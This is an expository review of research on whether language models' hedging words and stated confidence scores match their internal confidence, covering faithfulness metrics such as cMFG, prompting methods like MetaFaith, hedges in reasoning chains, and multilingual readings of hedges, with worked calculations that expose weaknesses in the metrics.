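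The judge's decisiveness ratings are the weaker part of this procedure. Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 100 replies and found that the average ratings broadly agreed with the University of Illinois survey. But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported that ratings from the original scoring setup had a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey on 300 such replies. Its own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.88 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that agreement comes from the prompt itself, because its worked examples include survey-based values for several phrases, such as 0.689 for "probably". On longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness, the correlation was 0.63.

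Averaging the score over many questions creates another problem. If a model never hedges, its score on each answer is simply its confidence. Suppose it gives 900 answers with confidence 0.95 and 100 with confidence 0.25. It would average 0.88 without adjusting its wording at all. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten confidence bins of equal width and give each bin the same weight, however few answers it holds:

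$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bar F_j$$

Here $\bar F_j$ is the average score in bin $j$. The result, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), estimates how faithful the model would be if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the example, the two groups of answers would count equally, giving an average score of 0.60.

### What a model scores if its wording ignores its confidence

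Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline score for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but other strategies that ignore confidence score higher.

Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $c$, while its confidence $v$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap is

$$\int_0^1 |c-v|\,dv=\frac{c^2}{2}+\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}=c^2-c+\frac12$$

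so its cMFG is

$$\frac12+c-c^2$$

This is 0.5 when $c$ is 1 and peaks at 0.75 when $c$ is 0.5. If the decisiveness $D$ varies independently of confidence, the expected score is $\tfrac12+\mathbb{E}[D(1-D)]$, which is also between 0.5 and 0.75.

| Wording, whatever the model's confidence | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion every time | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certainly" every time | 0.95 | 0.55 |
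| "Probably" every time | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| "The odds are about even" every time | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A random level, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | varies | 0.67 |

The last row contradicts the 2024 paper, which says that answering at a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true only if the model picks at random between the two extremes of decisiveness.

A model can therefore score a cMFG of 0.70 even if its hedges carry no information about its confidence. Hedges can also be informative when the score is low. If decisiveness rose steadily from 0.8 to 1 as confidence rose from 0 to 1, the hedges would rank the model's answers perfectly by confidence, but the score would be only 0.60. cMFG measures whether the wording is at the right level on average, so checking whether it follows confidence from one answer to the next requires a correlation or a plot.

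Later papers have mostly not addressed this problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) warns that a model that hedges uniformly gives users no signal. But it describes 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence, and interprets current models' scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as weak alignment.

Gani and colleagues did revise the score, but for a different reason. Many models rarely have low confidence, so some of the ten bins are empty or nearly empty, and the score depends on the values researchers assign to them. If every empty bin counted as 0.5, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never fell below 0.6 would score only 0.70. Their version, cMFG*, uses bins with equal numbers of answers, weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers, and ignores confidence levels the model never has.

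This makes a fixed hedge look even better. For answers with a single claim and confidence between $a$ and $b$, a constant decisiveness of $(a+b)/2$ scores $1-(b-a)/4$. If a model's confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, that fixed hedge scores 0.90 and plain assertion scores 0.80. One remedy would be to shuffle the model's decisiveness ratings among its answers and recompute the score. If its hedges track its confidence, the original score should be higher than the shuffled one.

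The score also assumes that a model's "likely" means what it means to human readers. A model might use the word consistently but with a different meaning, and still score badly. This possibility motivates *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

### The first results

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's first Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. One set, PopQA, includes many questions about obscure people and works, so the models had reason to be unsure of many answers. Even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA.

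With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. These scores are close to the 0.5 baseline, which is the right comparison here because plain assertion should score about 0.5.

The researchers then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. GPT-4's score on PopQA rose to 0.58, and to 0.63 when the prompt included examples of confident and hedged answers. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 without the examples but fell back to 0.53 with them. On the other dataset, Natural Questions, which consists of real user queries, no model scored above 0.59. These scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer. The share of such questions rose from 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% with the instruction to hedge.

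Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is the highest score in the study, but a model that put "probably" in front of every answer would do slightly better. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's plots of decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, which show only a weak correlation. The instruction made the models hedge more, but they still hedged some high-confidence answers and gave some low-confidence ones without a hedge.

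### MetaFaith

The 2024 study covered five closed models and short factual answers. Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their ten datasets ranged from trivia and unanswerable questions to mathematics, science and common sense. They again compared each claim with 20 other responses, but generated these with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. The share of responses that agree with a claim is therefore not a direct estimate of how often the model would give the same answer.

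Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Empty bins are a likelier explanation for scores below 0.5 than the one Liu and colleagues give, which is that the models did worse than a random level of decisiveness would. When a model asserts everything, its score on each answer equals its confidence, so if all ten confidence bins contain answers, their average must be between 0.45 and 0.55. Yet GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on a dataset about hallucinations, and Tülu 3 70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Liu and colleagues report that decisiveness was often near 1 without the instruction, so the wording alone is unlikely to have produced such low scores. Some of the later improvement may also come from changes in which bins contain answers.

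Four short instructions, such as asking the model to hedge as a person would, raised cMFG by up to 0.2. The exact wording made little difference. Even with the best instruction for each dataset, the models averaged only 0.50 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's average decisiveness rose with its average confidence across datasets. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. This comparison is better evidence than the cMFG scores that the hedging failed to follow confidence, because it doesn't depend on the bins. However, it compares whole datasets rather than individual answers.

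More elaborate prompts helped a little. The researchers tried 12 kinds, including personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words, on five models and three question sets. Examples with written-out reasoning gave the most consistent gains, 0.02 to 0.08 over the simple instruction. Plain examples helped four of the models but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.55.

Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy had mixed or very poor results. Moving confidence closer to accuracy need not bring it closer to the model's wording. Liu and colleagues tried three on four models and four datasets:

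- Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities, raised cMFG in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in five.
- Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model set out facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, scored 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 without it.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance, which gives less weight to irrelevant tokens when estimating uncertainty, scored 0.10 to 0.17.

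Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration methods harm faithfulness. This is too strong for temperature scaling, and the result for Shifting Attention to Relevance is hard to interpret because that method estimates confidence and doesn't change what a model writes. The drop to 0.10 may mean that its estimates were on a different scale or fell into only a few bins.

Liu and colleagues' own method, MetaFaith, borrows from research on metacognition, a person's ability to monitor their own thinking. They use a master prompt to have a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write instructions for the model under test. The instructions, which come in three kinds, go into that model's system prompt alongside the simple request to hedge. With the first kind, the model writes down "meta-thoughts" about its confidence before answering. The second describes the model as an agent that is highly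 sensitive to its own uncertainty. The third adds examples of hedging language to that description, and it worked best. The 20 versions of each kind gave similar results.

MetaFaith needs no training and no access to the model's weights. It raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with the simple instruction. Liu and colleagues report a largest relative improvement of 61%. Human raters preferred MetaFaith replies to the simply prompted ones 83% of the time, although people may like a carefully hedged reply whether or not the hedges match the model's confidence.

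To find out what the description of the model contributed, they removed it and kept the examples of hedging language. These are the scores on PopQA:

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

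The description helped every model, but the examples alone account for between half and just over three-quarters of each model's gain. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, the highest score a model can get by always using the same hedge. These averages don't show whether the prompts made the models better at matching their words to their confidence or just made them hedge more often and more strongly.

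Newer models score in the same range. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied MetaFaith prompts to three frontier models and measured their average cMFG* over ten datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. GPT-5 scored only 0.50 on PopQA. For answers with a single claim, a fixed hedge in the middle of a model's confidence range would score at least 0.75 on this measure. Because the prompts asked for hedges, these results don't show how often the models hedge on their own.

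The same paper found that MetaFaith prompts lowered accuracy, from 31% to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% in Qwen3 8B, an effect mostly absent from the 2025 study. Training can raise faithfulness scores further, but in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B reached only 0.78 to 0.80 on PopQA, not far above the score for always using the same medium hedge.

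### Hedges inside long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and this working is full of hedges like "wait, maybe". Gani and colleagues (ICML 2026) examined whether these hedges match the model's confidence at each step, testing seven models on olympiad mathematics, expert-level science, law and logic puzzles. Their results apply to hedges in the working, which may differ from those in the final answer.

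Counting repeated answers doesn't work well for individual steps of a model's working. If a model solves a problem twice, it may take different steps in a different order, so step 12 of one solution may have no counterpart in the other. Gani and colleagues split the working into steps at blank lines, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, and estimated internal confidence in three ways.

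The first measure also uses resampling but holds the earlier steps fixed. The model writes ten continuations from the same point, each up to 200 tokens long, and a small judge model counts how many are consistent with the original step. To limit computation, the researchers check at most 20 steps in each chain of reasoning. This measures confidence in a step given everything before it, so a model can have high confidence in each step but low confidence in the answer when it starts.

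The second, called RCC, averages the probabilities of a step's tokens, using the network's final-layer activations to select those most related to the previous step. It then mixes the result $q_i$ with the confidence carried over from earlier steps:

$$p_i=0.4\,q_i+0.6\,p_{i-1}$$

If the first step has a confidence of 0.9 and the second a local value of 0.5, the second step gets 0.74. Doubt about one step therefore affects later steps too.

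The third, DeepConf, averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely candidates for each token, divides by 8, and caps the result at 1. The score is high when one candidate dominates, but it is not a probability. If the top candidate has 96% and the other four have 1% each, the score is only 0.46. The researchers chose 8 to suit the range of values in early experiments, so the size of the gap between DeepConf and decisiveness depends partly on that choice.

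The three measures disagreed about how faithful the same text was. Across whole pieces of working, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with resampling. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures order the texts identically and 0 if their orderings are unrelated. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because it barely changes the order. The hedging seems to track how predictable the text is from token to token much more closely than it tracks whether the model would take the same step again. The resampling estimate may also be noisier, since a continuation that takes another valid route can look inconsistent with the original step.

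Training a model to reason changed how much it hedged without a matching change in its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, with RCC as the confidence measure, they found:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
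| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded far less sure, but their internal confidence rose slightly. This is the reverse of the problem in 2024, when models asserted answers they were unsure of. The mismatch suggests that fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the hesitant style of their training examples. Their hedges may not have tracked confidence before fine-tuning either. Qwen2.5 scored 0.88 on cMFG*, but its wording was close to plain assertion, which scores well on that metric when confidence is high.

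Elsewhere in the study too, the models more often understated their confidence than overstated it, as measured by both RCC and DeepConf. They could still sound more certain than their accuracy justified. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 6% of the time, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68.

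The MetaFaith prompt that had worked best on ordinary models barely changed average faithfulness (cMFG*) here on any of the three confidence measures. Gani and colleagues' version told the model that it was precisely aware of its uncertainty and gave it 17 phrases to choose from, each with a number, such as 0.69 for "probably". Accuracy improved in some cases. The distilled model went from 63% to 77% on olympiad problems, while the decisiveness of its working stayed at about 0.84.

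### Hedging without being asked

Most people never tell a chatbot to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that five recent open-weight models produce on their own: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. In May 2026 they asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In the system prompt, they asked only for accurate and concise answers.

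The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, a share that ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron. They hedged somewhat more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), and 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. Hedging was barely better than guessing at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

The incomplete questions are a harder test because the model has to guess what they are about. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52%, up from 39% on the complete questions. They also hedged a larger share of their wrong answers, 27% compared with 22%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed.

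This study defined hedges narrowly. "I think" and "might" counted, but "likely" and "generally" were grouped with plain statements in a middle category. The 75.3% therefore includes some answers that this report would call hedged. The coding was also less settled than the two raters' complete final agreement implies. They agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect) and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the column again.

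Sadi and colleagues compared hedges with accuracy, not internal confidence. The service they used returned no token probabilities, and they didn't run their planned test of whether the models would repeat their answers. An unhedged wrong answer still matches a model's internal confidence if the model would give it every time. That is plausible for some of these questions, since 34 of the 142 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The incomplete questions are more suggestive of a mismatch, because a model has less reason to be sure when it doesn't know which chief the user means, but it might still settle on the same guess every time.

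## Do models use hedging words consistently in a way of their own?

The faithfulness scores for hedges all depend on how people read the words. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure of an answer, and never otherwise. If readers take "perhaps" to mean 50%, each of these answers has a 40-point gap between the model's confidence and the confidence its words convey, so the model scores badly. But anyone who knew how the model used "perhaps" could tell that it was 90% sure, and a program could replace the word with "highly likely" before the user saw it.

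In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to earlier work, including the 2024 study by Yona and colleagues. How people read hedges may also depend on their language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages rate hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini. Japanese speakers rated the most confident phrasings lower than speakers of the other languages did, though the phrasings also differed between languages.

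A model uses hedging words consistently in its own way only if each word stands for about the same level of confidence wherever the model uses it, and different words stand for different levels.

### The average confidence behind a word

Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* on 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They define a word's marker internal confidence as the model's average sampling consistency over the $S$ sentences in which it uses that word on a given task:

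$$\mathrm{MIC}(w)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,w}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

To compute $\mathrm{conf}(s)$, a judge model compares the sentence with 20 other answers. An answer that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence counts as half a contradiction.

Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in four sentences about films, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. The marker internal confidence of "perhaps" on this task is the average, 0.90. If two new sentences about films with "perhaps" have confidences of 0.80 and 0.95, they differ from that average by 0.10 and 0.05, so the error within the task is 0.075. If two sentences about chemistry with "perhaps" have confidences of 0.50 and 0.60, they differ from it by 0.40 and 0.30, so the error across tasks is 0.35.

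Two further measures describe how the words differ from each other. The spread is the standard deviation of the words' averages on a task, divided by their mean. The ranking correlation compares the order of the words on one task with their order on another. Sentences without a hedge are grouped together and treated as one additional word.

| Model | Error within tasks | Error across tasks | Spread between words | Ranking correlation | Ranking correlation, hedged sentences only |
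|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

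The models wrote all of these hedges under a system prompt that told them to hedge precisely, in one to three short sentences, so the results show how models choose among hedges when told to use them. Without such a request, the five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested left three-quarters of their wrong answers unhedged. Even if their hedging words had consistent meanings, those words would have flagged few of their errors.

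The prompt also allowed only one hedge per sentence, and Liu and Cohan discarded sentences that had more. This probably matters less, because when they removed the limit for three of the models, the average was only slightly above one hedge per sentence. But the study doesn't cover combinations such as "I think it might be", or long answers in which a hedge in one sentence applies to several others.

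### Small errors and similar words

Averaged over the 13 models, the error was 0.12 within tasks and 0.20 across them. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26, so knowing what "likely" means on one set of questions helps little in interpreting it on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

However, a model can have a low error without using hedges consistently. Suppose its confidence is between 0.85 and 1 in every sentence, and it picks its hedges at random. Every word would average about 0.93, and that average would never be off by more than 0.08. The error would be very low even though the hedges carried no information. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be close to this case, since its spread is only 0.08. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't include, would compare each model's error with the error from always predicting the task's average confidence,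 whatever the word.

Liu and Cohan conclude from the low spreads that models barely distinguish between hedges. This is convincing for the two Gemini 3 models but less so for the others. A model usually gives the answer it favours, so it rarely needs words like "unlikely". The University of Illinois medians for eight phrases from "about even" to "almost certain" have a spread of about 0.2 by the same formula, and most of the models are near or above that. However, some of the models' spread is noise, because a word had to appear only ten times on a task to be counted.

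MetaFaith-style prompts reduced the spread in all four models tested, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3 32B. Such prompts raise faithfulness scores based on human readings, but here they made the confidence behind different words more similar. This adds to the suspicion that those scores improve partly because of a better overall level of hedging.

### The same word on different tasks

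These are the averages for six words in Qwen3 32B. PopQA and SimpleQA ask for hard or obscure facts, HaluEval asks whether a given reply contains a hallucination, and MMLU and SciQ are multiple-choice tests:

| Word | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
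| Apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Changing the task usually matters more than changing the word. "Probably" ranges from 0.58 to 0.96 across datasets, while the six words on PopQA are all within 0.16 of each other. The order of the words is partly consistent. "Probably" is above "possibly" on all 11 datasets, but "might" is near the bottom on PopQA and at the top on SimpleQA.

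The average confidence behind a word can change between tasks even if the model's rule for choosing the word stays the same. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 1. The word might average 0.65 on hard questions, where the model's confidence is mostly near the bottom of that range, and 0.95 on easy ones. The error across tasks is therefore evidence against a precise code, such as "perhaps" for 90%, but it doesn't rule out a coarse one.

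Qwen3 32B doesn't fit the simplest coarse code either, in which "possibly" would cover a lower range of confidence than "probably", with no overlap. Average confidence is 0.86 for "possibly" on SciQ but 0.66 for "probably" on PopQA, so the ranges must overlap. To infer the model's confidence from the word, a reader would also have to know how hard the questions were. A more direct test would check whether the model uses the same hedging words in sentences with equal confidence from different tasks.

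### Hedging or not hedging

The ranking correlations seem to be the best evidence that models use hedging words consistently in a way of their own, but much of that consistency comes from unhedged sentences. The correlations were at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models, which suggests that the words keep their order even when their values change. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, however, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 in GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 in Gemini 3 Flash.

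One stable item can have this effect on its own. Suppose a model's unhedged sentences always have the highest average confidence, but the order of its four hedges by average confidence is random on every task. The rankings of all five items would still correlate at 0.5 on average between tasks. The effect is stronger when two tasks have fewer hedges in common.

The two exceptions were Qwen3 1.7B, whose correlation barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.80. In these two models, the hedges themselves keep a fairly stable order. It is unclear why these two differ, because the correlations for the larger Qwen3 models and the smaller Llama model all dropped.

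Reasoning models' answers were also more often right overall when their reasoning contained no hedges. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) searched the reasoning of seven models for hedges, using a separate word list for each model. About a quarter of 5,455 answers had reasoning with no hedges, and 96.1% of those answers were right, compared with roughly 80% of all answers. The share of answers with no hedges in their reasoning varied widely between models. It was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Qwen3 4B, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had only seven such answers, three of them wrong. The study measured accuracy, not internal confidence, and had only summaries of the reasoning for three of the models, including Claude and Gemini.

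### What sampling consistency might miss

Liu and Cohan measured internal confidence only by sampling, and their procedure has a weakness with hedged sentences because the judge compares the whole sentence, including the hedge, with the other answers. For example, Qwen3 32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" has a confidence of 1.00. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model was sure of the birthplace, because other answers that expressed the same doubt would also agree with the sentence.

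Weakly worded sentences are also hard to contradict. "It might be Belgrade" is compatible with an answer that says "It is probably Sarajevo", whereas "It is Belgrade" is not. This would push the averages for weak hedges up towards those for strong ones, and could hide part of a consistent pattern in how models use hedging words. The judge agreed with people on 98% of cases, but those people followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule out this problem.

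A measure based on token probabilities might give different results. In the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, hedging tracked the predictability of the text much better than it tracked a measure based on resampling.

### Codes for accuracy

Liu, Zong and colleagues had earlier looked for a consistent link between models' hedging words and their accuracy. They defined a word or phrase's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were right. If a model is right in 80 of the 100 answers where it writes "fairly certain", the phrase has a confidence of 80%. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B, on seven sets of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and told the models to add one hedge after each answer.

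When each hedging word was given a confidence value learned from a dataset's training questions, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on that dataset's test questions but 17.7 points on other datasets. The confidence numbers the models stated had an error of 16.6 points. Within a dataset, the words therefore look better calibrated than the numbers, but the comparison is uneven because only the words had their values fitted to that dataset. Giving every word the same value, the dataset's average accuracy, could also produce a low error. The average ranking correlation was just 0.21, and it did not change when the researchers kept only words that appeared at least 100 times.

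These results alone could not rule out that models use each hedging word consistently for a particular level of internal confidence. Even if a model wrote "perhaps" at exactly 90% confidence on every task, the accuracy of its "perhaps" answers would vary with how well calibrated that confidence was. The accuracy of answers using each word tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and Cohan's study measures confidence directly and finds much the same instability.

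A model's hedging words can be useful even if it uses them imperfectly, as long as someone works out what they mean for that model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first scored hedges using a table of how people interpret 115 phrases. These scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school arithmetic. Their method, VOCAL, instead learns a score for each phrase from the model's own right and wrong answers. It also pulls the scores of phrases with similar meanings closer together, so that rare phrases don't get extreme scores. The learned scores predicted correctness better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that sample several.

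The models in that study were told to hedge and given a list of phrases to use. VOCAL learns from whether answers are correct, so its success shows that the choice of words is related to accuracy. That relationship could come from the difficulty of the question as well as from the model's confidence in its answer. If the values of words change between tasks as much as both Liu studies found, a table learned on one kind of question may need to be relearned for another.

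## The gap between stated confidence and token probabilities

A number seems easier to interpret than a hedge, since 95% should mean the same thing on every task and to every reader. Many researchers therefore ask a model to state its confidence as a number, then compare that number with the probabilities the model gave its answers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways the two can agree. They can rise and fall together across questions, which correlation measures; they can be close in value; and both can match the share of answers that are right, which is calibration.

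Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions and says it is 95% sure each time:

| Question | Stated confidence | Probability of the chosen option | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | Yes |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | No |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | Yes |
| 4 | 95% | 93% | Yes |
| 5 | 95% | 91% | No |

The stated confidence and the token probabilities differ by only 2.4 points on average. But the stated confidence is 95% for every answer, so it can't track changes in the token probabilities, and the correlation between the two is undefined. Both are also poorly calibrated, because they average 95% and only 60% of the answers are right.

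Now suppose the model's stated confidence levels are 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91%, and the token probabilities are 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%. The correlation is 1, but the average gap is 35 percentage points. The average probability now matches the accuracy, but the stated levels are as overconfident as before.

### Scores bunched near the top of the scale

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most of them with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used eight classification tasks, from judging grammar to answering exam questions, with up to 200 questions each. The researchers asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, then compared the score with the probability of the chosen option. Because the models gave their confidence as numbers, the results don't show whether hedging words track those probabilities.

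On individual questions, the average correlation between the scores and the probabilities was 0.135, so they shared less than 2% of their variance. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, when the researchers reduced each combination of model, task and prompt to one average score and one average probability. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models tended to have higher values than base models on both measures. Among base models alone the correlation was 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it was zero.

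Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to scores bunched near the top of the scale. Small base models mostly answered 8 or 10. If a model gives a 9 whether its internal confidence is 0.6 or 0.9, the score can't be used to tell the two apart. Larger base models used more of the scale and had higher correlations. In larger instruction-tuned models, the option probabilities were also bunched near 1, so there was little variation for the scores to match. A comparison of two Qwen generations fits this account. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.23 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in its Qwen3 successor, and the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22 between the two generations.

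Using more of the scale would not fix everything. In the study's regressions, a wider spread of scores went with higher correlations but also with larger gaps between scores and probabilities. Some of this is arithmetic. For stated confidence $S$ and token probability $T$, with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and correlation $r$, the average squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-T)^2\bigr]=(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_T^2-2r\,\sigma_S\sigma_T$$

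When $r$ is only 0.135, the last term is small, so spreading out the scores usually widens the gap. To narrow it, a model would have to spread its scores and also match them to the right answers. The study is correlational and does not explain why the scores bunch at 8 or 10.

The scores also changed in response to remarks that should not matter. The researchers put short remarks containing praise, criticism or irrelevant material before the questions for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average score rose from 8.43 to 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after irrelevant remarks. In all three cases, the correlation with token probabilities fell, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the models to make their scores reflect their final-layer probabilities had no significant effect.

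Zhang and colleagues also report that the two signals agree better on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. The trend across all eight tasks could easily have been due to chance, and it became significant only when they excluded a task about humorous misspellings of names.

For the two tasks with free-text answers, the confidence scores were compared with semantic entropy over five samples. On trivia questions, the correlations for ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59, and nine of the ten had a higher correlation than their base versions. On questions about a passage, most correlations were near zero. The prompts may have put base models at a disadvantage because they contained example answers with random confidence scores. A base model that continued this pattern would give arbitrary scores too.

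Even a weak confidence signal can improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano answered each classification question 16 times, and a majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence score from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. Weighting by a three-level label, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised it to only 75.3%, which fits with coarser scales losing information.

### Four signals in seven languages

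Terranova and colleagues compared stated numbers and token probabilities with repeated sampling and confidence expressed in words. To score the words, they used native speakers' ratings of GPT-5 mini's hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each of 80 answers per language, seven to ten readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer.

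The researchers then fitted a beta distribution to each expression. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They chose the parameters that put as much probability as possible inside the readers' intervals:

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\sum_i \log\bigl[F_{\alpha,\beta}(u_i)-F_{\alpha,\beta}(l_i)\bigr]$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are reader $i$'s lower and upper bounds, and $F$ gives the probability below a point. A reader who answers 60% to 90% shifts the curve towards that range without favouring any value in it.

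Readers' intervals averaged 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language, so even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a range of confidence levels. For 11% of the expressions, and 25% of those in Japanese, readers split into groups whose intervals did not overlap. One Japanese sentence meant roughly "I can't say for certain, but it may be A". Some readers took the double hedge as close to zero confidence, others as low to moderate.

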